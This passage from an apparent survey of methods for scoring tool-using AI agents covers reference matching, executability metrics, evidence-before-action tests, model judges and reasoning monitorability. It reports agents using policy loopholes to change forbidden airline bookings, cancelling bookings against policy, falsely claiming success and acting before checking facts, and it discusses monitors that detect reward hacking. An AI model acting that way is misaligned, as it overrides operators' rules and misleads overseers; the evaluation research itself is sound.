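The original benchmark has 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel and finance, and 5,670 requests. Many requests come in a "simple" version that spells out what is needed and a "hard" version that only implies it. He and colleagues checked whether tool names matched exactly and checked arguments separately. On requests with independent calls, Claude 4 used exactly the right set of tools for 84.6% of the simple versions but only 44.5% of the hard ones. In these tests, the models received all the tools for the relevant field in advance.

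*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses only hard requests and hides the tools behind a search function, so the agent has to find each tool before it can call it. The study defines three kinds of recall:

- *Discovery recall* is the share of reference tools that the agent's searches returned.
- *Selection recall* is the share of reference tools that the agent called.
- *Usage recall* is the share of reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments.

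*Usage precision* is the share of the agent's task-related calls that match a reference call, so wrong, malformed and repeated calls all lower it.

One request in the study was for a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity and inclusion, and a definition of "excellent". The reference sequence has one tool for each part. The agent made a single broad search that returned a dictionary tool but nothing for the other two parts, so its discovery recall was at most 1/3. It then answered from its own knowledge and invented plausible links.

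The study mainly tested whether an agent does better with written lessons from its earlier runs. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, worked through four sequences of 200 tasks under each of four conditions: no lessons, lessons from failures, lessons from successes, and both. The first 20 tasks of each sequence only supplied material for lessons, which left 720 scored runs per condition. A different model judged the final answers.

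| Lessons | Discovery recall | Selection recall | Usage recall | Usage precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 73.2% |

Without lessons, the agent failed to find about 25% of the reference tools and found but never called another 7%. Wrong arguments lowered usage recall by only about 2 more points, a figure that is approximate because usage recall counts calls rather than tools. A developer who saw only the usage recall of 66% might start by rewriting the argument descriptions, even though most of the loss occurs in the search step. Lessons of both kinds raised discovery recall by 5.9 points and usage recall by 6.4, so this gain also came mostly from better searches.

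All three kinds of recall and the share of correct answers were significantly higher with any type of lesson than with none. The differences in correct answers among the three lesson types could be due to chance.

The test environment favours the reference path. A tool returns its recorded result only if it belongs to the reference and the agent supplies the right arguments. Any other call returns a failure message, even if it would have worked in reality. An agent that tries a sensible alternative therefore loses precision and can't finish the task that way. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* acknowledges that the benchmark's single reference path penalises valid alternatives.

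### Grading the path or the product

The main objection to reference matching can be set out in four steps:

1. Many tasks have more than one valid path.
2. A reference lists one path, or a few.
3. A match score can fall when a run leaves the listed paths, whether or not its own path is valid.
4. Match scores therefore penalise some valid work.

The number of valid paths through a task depends partly on the tools. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents in simulated environments, notes that calls which only read data can often come in any order, and that settings such as the maximum number of results can vary harmlessly. He et al. reduced the number of valid paths by removing duplicate tools. A company can rarely do this for an agent that searches the open web or writes software.

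A reference can list more than one path, but *DynSTEER* (2026) reports that most existing evaluators rely on a single one. Even a long list covers only the solutions that someone thought of or that an earlier agent found. Exact match penalizes any run that differs from every listed path, but the other metrics are less strict. Recall, for instance, ignores extra calls and falls only when a reference call is missing.

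The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much valid work exact match rejects. Results from He et al. give some idea. On hard requests with independent calls, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer 38.0% of the time but used exactly the reference tools only 15.5% of the time. Exact match therefore gave a score of 0 to at least 22.5% of the requests even though the answer was correct. Some of those runs may not deserve credit, since a model can sometimes answer from memory after calling the wrong tools.

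Sahoo and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. Of 1,136 programming runs that passed their tests, 122 got a low process score, and the researchers call these "Lucky Passes". Their software classified 15 of the 122 as valid solutions reached by an unusual route, which supports the objection, but classified 41 as incomplete fixes that passed only because the tests had gaps.

Anthropic considers it too rigid to require specific calls in a specific order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not expect. Its guide advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have found an unexpected but valid approach in the flight-booking task it "failed".

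In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports tests with a simulated airline whose policy banned changes to basic economy bookings. The grader treated refusal as the correct response to a request for such a change. In some runs, Opus 4.5 cancelled the booking and made a new one. In others, it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. After Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The loophole accounts for an unknown part of that increase.

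This case supports the advice less than it first appears to, because a grader that checked only the final booking would also have failed these runs. The test accepted only a refusal, which leaves the booking unchanged, and both loopholes change it. It is also debatable whether the agent's solution was valid. The customer got what they wanted, but according to the system card, the agent followed the letter of the policy and not its spirit. When Anthropic stated in the policy that changes were not allowed by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

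The best reply to the objection is that some steps are required whatever the outcome. Suppose the shop requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before it pays a refund. If the customer is honest, the payment is the same whether or not the agent checks, so a grader that sees only the outcome can't detect the skipped step. Anthropic's example of a refund test requires a call to `verify_identity`, along with calls that process the refund and send a confirmation. A grader for this rule also has to confirm that the identity check came before the payment, because a later check can't stop a refund from going to the wrong person.

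Reference matching is sound when a departure from the reference is an error. This happens when a rule requires a particular call, when one call depends on another's result, or when only one tool can do the job and the request fixes its arguments. Simple tests of single function calls often meet the last condition. In other cases, a low match score is a good reason to read the run but doesn't show that it failed. The reference also has to be correct, or agents that do the task properly will score low.

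A high match score doesn't establish success either, so evaluators usually need to combine it with an outcome check. *EnvFactory* adds the two together when it trains agents:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length,

where R_traj measures the match with the reference calls, R_state compares the final database with the correct one, P_length penalises long runs, and α and γ set the weights. A sum can give credit to a failed run. If R_traj compared only tool names and α were 0.5, run B would earn 0.5 before the length penalty, although the customer was underpaid.

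Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) limit this problem in *ARCHER*, which trains small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. They reward similarity to a reference only if the answer is correct or the run used the calculator well enough. They argue that without this condition, the reward could reinforce solutions that look good but have wrong computations.

The shop can apply the same principle with three checks. The refund must be 26, the agent must have read the current policy before any attempt to pay, and the email must state the amount paid. Run A fails the second check because the agent tried to pay 40 before reading the current policy, and run B fails the first two. An agent that reads the policy before the order, or looks up the order twice, passes all three.

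## Scoring a run without a reference sequence

A shop that handles thousands of customer requests can't write a reference trajectory for each one. Without a reference, it can still check whether each tool call executed and whether the agent gathered the necessary facts before it changed anything. It can also use a model judge to grade the run.

### Executable prefixes

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, define a tool call as executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema (the declared list of arguments and their types), its preconditions hold at that moment, and any value taken from an earlier result exists and has the right type. A *prefix*, the first k calls of a run, is executable if all k calls are. To score a run, a program restores the starting state and repeats the calls in order until one fails. Any sequence of calls gets full credit if none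 of them fails.

For a run of T calls, the *first-error depth* (FED) is the position of the first call that fails, or T + 1 if none does. In run A, the tool rejected the third of six calls, the attempt to refund 40, so the FED is 3. In run B, all four calls executed, so the FED is 5. Four other measures use the FED.

| Measure | Definition | Runs A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix survival curve, PEC(k) | share of runs with FED > k | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 for k = 1 to 5 |
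| Trajectory executability rate (TER) | share of runs with FED = T + 1 | 1/2 |
| Normalised area | average of (FED − 1)/T | 2/3 |
| Recovery rate (RR) | share of runs with FED ≤ T that still succeed | 1/1 |

The customer got the right refund in run A, which has a normalised area of 2/6, but was underpaid in run B, which has an area of 1.

Run B made no failing calls, but the survival curve still falls to 0 at k = 5 because that run ended after four calls. Every run stays in the denominator at every value of k, so the curve can fall because calls failed or because runs were short. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore also compute the surviving share among only the runs that have at least k calls.

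The measures split the success rate into two parts:

success rate = TER × s + (1 − TER) × RR,

where s is the success rate among fully executable runs. For runs A and B this is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so all the success in this pair comes from recovery after a failed call.

How much a failed call matters depends on the tool. In one example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent has to remove a contact and passes the phone number where the tool expects the contact's stored identifier. The tool finds no match and changes nothing. The agent then looks up the identifier and removes the contact. This run has a first-error depth of 1 and an area of 0, but the error only wasted one call. The same score would be more worrying for an agent whose calls spend money or can't be undone.

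### Same success rate, different trajectories

Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 6,768 runs, covering 564 tasks, three models and four ways of running the agent. The tasks came from BFCL, from ToolSandbox (a benchmark whose tools keep state between calls) and from the airline and retail parts of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks.

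| Method | Fully executable | Success | Runs with a failed call | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 0.69 | 0.61 | 61 | 0.00 |
| Plan written but not enforced | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44 | 0.00 |
| Plan enforced without a check | 0.47 | 0.94 | 106 | 0.88 |
| Plan checked, then enforced | 0.94 | 0.94 | 12 | 0.00 |

In the last method, a second model call checks the plan for missing tools, wrong arguments and unmet preconditions, and the planner can revise it before the agent acts. The last two methods had the same success rate, but more than half of the runs without the check included a failed call. The contrast was larger with the weaker Llama-4 Maverick, which succeeded in 148 of 200 runs with unchecked plans, but only after a failed call in 138 of them.

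Plan checking did not give the same benefit on τ³-bench. With GPT-5.4, 93% of runs were fully executable with or without the check, and the success rate was 46% with it and 51% without. The checked version spent about 22% more time on model calls. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance can become outdated once a customer starts replying, but they did not test this. The check uses extra computation, which may account for some of the gain on BFCL.

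The τ³-bench results also show how much this kind of scoring can miss. With plain ReAct, GPT-5.4 made no failing call in 155 of 164 runs but succeeded in only 43% of the 164, so more than half of the fully executable runs failed, as run B did. Executability is useful for finding malformed calls and skipped preconditions, but it doesn't show whether a refund was correct.

### Evidence before action

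An agent can make a valid call without knowing whether it should. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, test for this with a list of facts instead of a list of calls. They define a *consequential action* as a tool call that changes the application's data or has an outside effect, such as a refund. For each such action a, the test's author lists the facts R(a) that the agent must establish first:

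a is supported if and only if every fact in R(a) was established before a.

The agent may find the facts in any order, using any tool that returns them. A program keeps an "evidence ledger" that links each fact to the call that returned it and to the thing it describes. An amount of $49.99 read from charge C1 doesn't count as evidence about charge C2, even if both amounts are the same. Out-of-date evidence doesn't count either.

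Both refund runs fail this test if the shop requires the agent to know the current refund amount before it tries to pay.

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases the model only has to judge a proposed action. In 175 the agent should investigate and then do nothing, in 131 it should take a single action, and in 264 it should take several actions that depend on one another. The researchers ran five models in two harnesses each, three times per case.

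For the single-action cases, they define the *premature action rate* as

PAR = (runs whose first consequential attempt came before the investigation was complete) ÷ (runs with any consequential attempt).

It ranged from 37.0% to 66.9% across the ten combinations of model and harness. When the agent completed its investigation before acting, it met every requirement in at least 93% of runs for nine combinations and in 83% for the other. Agents in these cases therefore failed much more often by acting too early than by carrying out an action badly.

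Stopping too early was also common. When the right response was to do nothing, agents gave up before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. An outcome check would pass those runs, because the database correctly stayed unchanged.

The premature action rate is strict because it counts an action as premature if the agent skipped any required look-up, even one that would have changed nothing. A single-action case requires about 6.5 look-ups on average. In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from 43 cases, and three agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. Nearly all of these runs included a call to the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before the action. The agents were more cautious when the requester assured them that the missing record had already been checked, acting in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases.

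Asking a model whether an action is allowed is a poor substitute for this kind of test. With all the evidence supplied, three agents correctly approved a proposed action in 95% to 99% of 100 cases. In the same cases, they succeeded 28% to 52% of the time when they had to find the evidence and act. Most of this gap seems to come from having to work out which action to take. In a follow-up where the agents received a proposed action in both conditions, the gap was much smaller for most agents and reversed for one.

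Members of the research team reviewed 300 actions and disagreed with the ledger's verdict on five. But the method depends on someone writing a correct list of facts for each type of task. That is still less work than writing a reference trajectory for every request, because one list can cover all refunds for late orders.

### Grading with a rubric

Some qualities, such as whether an email answers the customer's question, are hard to express as a rule. Evaluators often use a model judge to score these qualities against a rubric, which lists the criteria and the possible scores for each.

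*ASTRA* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, has a typical rubric for whole runs. It averages seven scores:

- how well the agent understood the request
- how good its first plan was
- how well it understood each tool result
- how well it used each result in the next call
- the share of calls that succeeded
- the share of calls that were necessary
- the quality of the final answer

The last score depends on whether the answer fits the request and faithfully summarises the run. Run B could do well on all seven scores, because the agent used the policy it had read and reported the refund it had made. The equal weights are a further problem, because a run that scores 0 for its final answer can still get 6/7, or 0.86, overall.

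Other rubrics grade each step. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (reasonable but of little use) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Every step that depends on an earlier error also gets −1 until the agent corrects it. Run A would probably get +1, 0, −1, +1, +1, +1. Run B would get +1, −1, −1, −1, which reflects its outcome better than its normalised area of 1. Two people who labelled the same step agreed 89.1% of the time.

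Fan and colleagues then compared the judgments of 20 models with these labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Judging by the published step counts, a judge that approved every step would match on roughly 63%, and several small models scored lower than that. The two judges examined in detail gave +1 too often and did worst on neutral steps, perhaps because the value of a search often becomes clear only later. Finding the first faulty step was harder, and the best judge did so in 65.8% of runs.

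Step grades can still be a useful addition to a verdict on the whole run. Fan and colleagues used judges to choose among eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, accuracy was 56.6% when they used only verdicts on the final result and 64.2% when they also used step grades. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 77.4%.

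A judge can also give the right grade for the wrong reason. *Counsel* (2026) therefore collects human assessments of the critiques that judges write about individual steps, so that developers can check whether a judge found the actual error.

### How often judges agree with people

Reported agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as a person on 96% of 941 decisions. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.90. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, found a correlation of 0.85 between its judge's rubric scores and people's over 128 runs. The judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias in either direction.

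Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, got a very different result on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's database check on only 56.2% of runs.

The difference arises partly because the studies compare the judge with different things. *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026) deliberately gave its human graders exactly what the judge received, including a list of the changes to the database. This is a fair test of whether the judge applies the criteria as a person would, but it can't reveal errors caused by information missing from the record they share, because the graders can miss the same facts. A database check can reveal such errors, and Im's judge had to work without the database.

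The disagreement matters most when an agent does something it shouldn't. In one of Im's runs, a customer asks an airline's agent for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent cancels the booking anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. Two people labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when it had the policy or the full transcript. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

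A rule with no model call caught all 11. It checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one happened. This works well against forbidden changes, but in a live service it isn't always clear in advance whether a change is due. The rule would also pass run B, because a refund was due and the agent made one.

### Why judges miss failures in the database

τ²-bench's grader compares two databases. A judge that reads only the transcript has neither, so it has to infer the final state from the calls and the correct state from the request and the policy. In run B, the policy the agent read, the refund and the email all give the amount as 20. The transcript looks like a success unless the judge notices the word "outdated" in an argument and knows that the current amount is 26.

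Without a reference sequence, judge models tend to score a run by how the conversation sounds. In the study of false success claims discussed earlier, Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on 295 runs from τ²-bench. No combination of model and prompt distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges also rated failed runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success.

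It isn't clear how much of this is due to missing information. Advani gave some of the judges the full task specification, and the best score was then 0.632. These judges still had to work out what had happened in the run, since the specification describes only what should have happened. A second test, in which judges saw only the sequence of calls from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, suggests that judges also fail to use information they have. Even when the prompt stated that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change, the best AUROC was 0.54. The judges seemed to treat long, complicated sequences as a sign of success. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls this trajectory-length bias and measures it by adding useless steps to a correct run.

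A judge model can also mark successful runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to judge their 660 runs of τ-bench, and it called 99% of them failures. Its confidence in each verdict didn't help rank the runs either (AUROC 0.433). In these tasks, a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a run in which the agent gave up.

Judges score runs better when they have access to the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored the final state of each run, where there was one, and let the judge inspect it with tools or search for evidence. Over 155 tasks and 516 runs, this raised the judges' F1 by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. A judge with tools still has to decide what to look up and when it has seen enough. Where the correct state is known, code can compare the databases directly, so that part doesn't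 need a judge.

When nobody can check the state of every run, a simple text classifier may be a better first filter than a judge. Advani trained one on the words in τ²-bench transcripts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. About half of the classifier's alerts were false alarms. The classifier transferred poorly between airline and retail tasks, with an AUROC of at most 0.69, until it had 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Im's results suggest that stronger judges miss less.

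### What calibration repairs

Suppose a judge approves 80% of the shop's runs. The true success rate may be quite different, but the shop can estimate it if people label a sample of runs that the judge has also graded. The sample gives two numbers. The *sensitivity* s is the share of good runs that the judge approves, and the *false-positive rate* α is the share of failed runs that it approves. If θ is the true success rate, the judge's approval rate is q = sθ + α(1 − θ). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves this for θ:

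θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

If the judge approves 95% of good runs and 40% of failed ones, then θ = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%, which is about 7 points below the uncorrected figure of 80%.

The correction depends on the gap s − α. With s = 0.95 and α = 0.90, an approval rate of 94% implies a success rate of 80%, but an approval rate of 93% implies 60%. Sampling error could easily change the approval rate by one percentage point. A judge can have high accuracy and still have a small gap. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, where 596 of 660 runs failed, a judge that rejected every run would be right 90% of the time, but its gap would be zero.

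The labelled sample also adds uncertainty. If it contains only 20 failed runs, the standard error of an α of 0.40 is about 11 percentage points, which alone gives the corrected success rate a standard error of about 5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the judged runs. A shop whose agent rarely fails may have to label many runs to find enough failures.

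Calibration corrects the average, not individual verdicts. The shop would know that about 27% of its refunds went wrong, but not which ones. The correction also holds only while s and α stay the same, and both can change with the agent. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped. A new version of the agent could therefore appear to have improved when it only sounds more confident. The shop should label a fresh sample whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

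## Reasons recorded before a tool call

The log of run B shows that the agent requested the outdated policy, but not why. The agent may have believed that the outdated policy applied, or it may have meant to request the current one and filled in the wrong value. The first case calls for clearer instructions and the second for a clearer tool description. A *reason-before annotation* is text the agent writes before a tool call to explain why it is making the call. It can help a reader tell these cases apart, and the result can't have influenced it because the agent writes it before the result arrives.

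### Forms of the annotation

An agent can leave its reason in several places:

- *Free text between calls*, as in ReAct.
- *A field in the tool call.* Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add a text argument called `think` to each tool. The harness removes it before it runs the function, so the tool itself works as before. Their field is optional, but a shop that wants a reason for every refund could make it required.
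- *Blocks that the prompt asks for.* When developers test their tools with an agent, Anthropic recommends that they instruct it to write a reasoning block and a feedback block before each call. The developers then read these to find out why the agent does or doesn't use a tool.
- *The model's own thinking.* Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some also do so between tool calls. Some providers return this text in a separate field, while others return only a summary or withhold it.

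If the reason is a field, its position matters. A model writes its output from start to finish, so Wei and colleagues factor the probability of a call as

P(reason, arguments | context) = P(reason | context) × P(arguments | context, reason).

The model writes its reason for a tool call before it writes the arguments. A reason written after the arguments can only be a comment on a choice the model has already made. The harness also has to log the call as the model wrote it, because the version that reaches the function no longer contains the reason.

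### What a useful reason contains

"Checking the policy" would be true of almost any call to `get_policy`. A more useful record gives the goal, the expected result and what would count against the choice. For the second call of the refund task, it might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the refund for a late delivery under the current policy |
| Expected result | A policy marked as current, with one amount for late deliveries |
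| Counts against the choice | An end date that has passed, or a mention of a newer version |

If the agent had written this in run B, a reader would see at once that the argument refers to the outdated policy, although the goal refers to the current one. Other reasons would have revealed other faults. For example, the order record, which the agent had already read, might state that the current policy applies.

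| Reason before `get_policy(outdated)` | Likely fault | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| "I need the current policy." | Wrong argument | The description of the version argument |
| "Refunds follow the policy from the day of the order." | Wrong belief about the rule | The agent's instructions |
| "The order record lists the outdated policy." | Misread result | The format of the order record |

Without a reason, all three runs would leave the same log.

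### Checking a call against its reason

The wrong argument in the first row is an example of an *action mismatch*, a call that contradicts the reason given for it. The term comes from *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a diagnostic program called AgentScope. The paper groups ten types of failure into three categories. Reasoning failures include overlooking relevant information, control-flow failures include stopping too early, and action failures include action mismatches and runtime errors.

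AgentScope's test for a mismatch looks at each action together with the reasoning step before it. It reports a violation if, for some step t,

not aligned(purposeₜ₋₁, actionₜ, tool nameₜ, tool argumentsₜ).

The function `aligned` calls a model judge to check whether the type of action matches the intent, whether the tool suits the task and whether the action advances that task. The test should flag the first row of the table but pass the second, where the call is consistent with a false belief.

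The judge can also be wrong. Bi and colleagues inserted faults into 303 runs, and the failure types that AgentScope reported included the correct one in about 42% to 46% of cases. That range covers all ten failure types together, so it is weak evidence of how well AgentScope identifies mismatches.

Code can sometimes replace the judge if the reason is recorded in a form that code can read. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When a simple program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the decision and the move seemed to differ in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to write the decision on a labelled line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an option that the model mentioned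 and then rejected. The shop could avoid this by adding a field for the policy version the agent wants, which code can compare with the argument in the tool call. Real mismatches may be more common there than in poker, because a tool call can have many arguments, while a poker move is one of a few words.

A larger problem in Wang's study was that decisions did not follow from the reasons given for them. Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the lowest chance that would justify staying in the hand, the decision rule and its decision. In one hand the two numbers were 0.42 and 0.167, and the rule was to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but Haiku decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules like this made up 33.4% of the 653 errors Wang could classify, and in 99.5% of these cases the model was too cautious. Telling the model to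 apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A mismatch check would miss these errors, because the model did what it said it would do. To find them, a reader or a program has to check whether the decision follows from the stated numbers and rule.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) uses a simpler check, which looks for cases where an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning and then makes a forbidden tool call. The check needs no extra model call, but it works only when the reasoning is visible and the wording of the risk matches the program's search patterns.

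### How writing a reason changes the agent

A reason written before a tool call becomes part of the model's context, so it can change the call. Adding a reason field can therefore change how the agent behaves, and its developers have to measure its success rate again.

Several studies have compared agents with and without written reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested their `think` field on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool on τ-bench. The tool accepts a thought as text and, as Willison notes in *The "think" tool*, does nothing with it. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, limited how many tokens small models could write before choosing among two to four functions. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compares tool selection by three Qwen models with their built-in thinking switched on and off.

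| Source | Model and form of reasoning | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o, `think` field | ToolBench pass rate | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, `think` field | ToolBench pass rate | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "think" tool and examples | τ-bench airline | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "think" tool | τ-bench retail | 78.3% | 81.2% |
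| Qi | Qwen2.5-1.5B, up to 32 tokens | Correct calls | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Qi | Qwen2.5-1.5B, up to 256 tokens | Correct calls | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| *ToolSearcher* | Qwen3.6-27B, built-in thinking | Tool-selection F1 | 0.461 | 0.268 |

The `think` field's effect is small, perhaps because the agents in both conditions already wrote ReAct-style thoughts. The airline result came from using the tool with a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about airline requests. Without those examples, the tool helped less and did about as well as Claude's built-in reasoning mode, extended thinking. Anthropic found no benefit for tasks that need only a single call or several independent ones. It has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases.

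OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reports that explicit planning raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%. The suggested instruction is to plan before each function call and reflect on the results of earlier ones, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of writing a reason before the call. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers unless prompted to. A reason field probably adds less accuracy to a model that already reasons before answering, though the developer may still want the field as a record.

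In Qi's breakdown of errors, the share of tasks in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the wrong function from the list fell from 30.5% to 1.5% when it wrote a brief reason of up to 32 tokens. The share with the right function but wrong arguments rose from 19.5% to 32.0%, presumably because the model chose the right function in more tasks. Run B's error was in an argument, so a brief reason might not have prevented it.

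With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the model often abandoned a correct choice. In 18% of tasks it named a function that wasn't on the list, such as `photosynthesis.process` for a question about the weather. A template that made the model begin with a function name eliminated these invented functions and matched the accuracy of 32 tokens of free reasoning. These are small, older models whose reasoning the software cut off at a fixed length, so the best length for them is a poor guide for current models. Newer models can also select tools less well with thinking on. All three models in the *ToolSearcher* tests scored lower, although two of them lost only 0.035 and 0.051.

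Reasoning also costs money. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing a "think" scratchpad from a puzzle-solving system cut the cost by 32%, but the share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%.

The effect on following rules can be much larger. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background job occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots, or with a correct table of every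 lock, did not give the same benefit.

A reason can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later event then locked it. When the agent acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if its old notes were still in the context and in 10 if they had been removed. When it had the notes and reasoned again, it moved the file in 21. Old reasoning can still be useful. In episodes of 16 turns, keeping all of it cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7% for an agent that also reasoned at each step. *DeepTool* (2026) reports better results on all seven of its benchmarks when the model keeps its thinking between calls, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends an interface that preserves it. The shop can therefore keep earlier reasons in the context, but it should ask for a new one immediately before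 each payment.

### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A stated reason is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the call. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's rationale for using a tool may be a plausible justification for a choice already made. Reading the rationale can't show which it is, so researchers change the reasoning or the input and observe whether the action changes.

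The reasoning an agent writes before an action influences that action. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was in a different state, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a similar test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Given a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after training in judging actions. Training can therefore change how closely an agent's actions follow the text before them, so a new model version may not behave like the old one in this respect.

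Written reasoning can influence a decision without fully explaining it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, as it moved through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. In the median decision, the preferred direction stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the text committed to a direction, and in 99.87% of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Transplanted reasoning still redirected the model's choices, so the earlier text probably helped to form the preference. But a sentence such as "I will go left because the key is there" may come after the choice it appears to explain. The same may be true of a one-line reason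 in a tool call, especially if the model has already reasoned elsewhere.

A reason can also leave out something that mattered. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions with hints to the answer. When the models used the hints, their reasoning acknowledged them in fewer than 20% of cases, according to *Mind the GAP*. The study didn't test tool calls, so the rate for agents could be quite different.

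*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that such tests have their own weakness, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a misleading note in a customer's message raises the share of wrong refunds from 10% to 30%. If the note never prevents an error, it caused two thirds of the wrong refunds. In the other third, the agent could leave the note out of its stated reason and still be faithful.

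Many developers care less about whether the reasoning is complete than about whether it reveals a particular problem. *Learning to Be Monitored* defines *monitorability* as how reliably a monitor can infer a property of interest, such as deception, from the reasoning. It depends on both the model and the monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025:

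- An *intervention* test changes the input and asks whether a monitor can find the cause of the changed behaviour in the reasoning.
- A *process* test uses problems with a known, limited set of solution paths and asks whether the monitor can tell which one the model took.
- An *outcome-property* test asks whether the monitor can find evidence in the reasoning for a known property of the output.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a short reason field may improve a small model's accuracy but still give a monitor little information. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors of programming agents detected more reward hacking (gaming the test instead of doing the task) when they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and outputs.

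### What the shop can conclude from a reason

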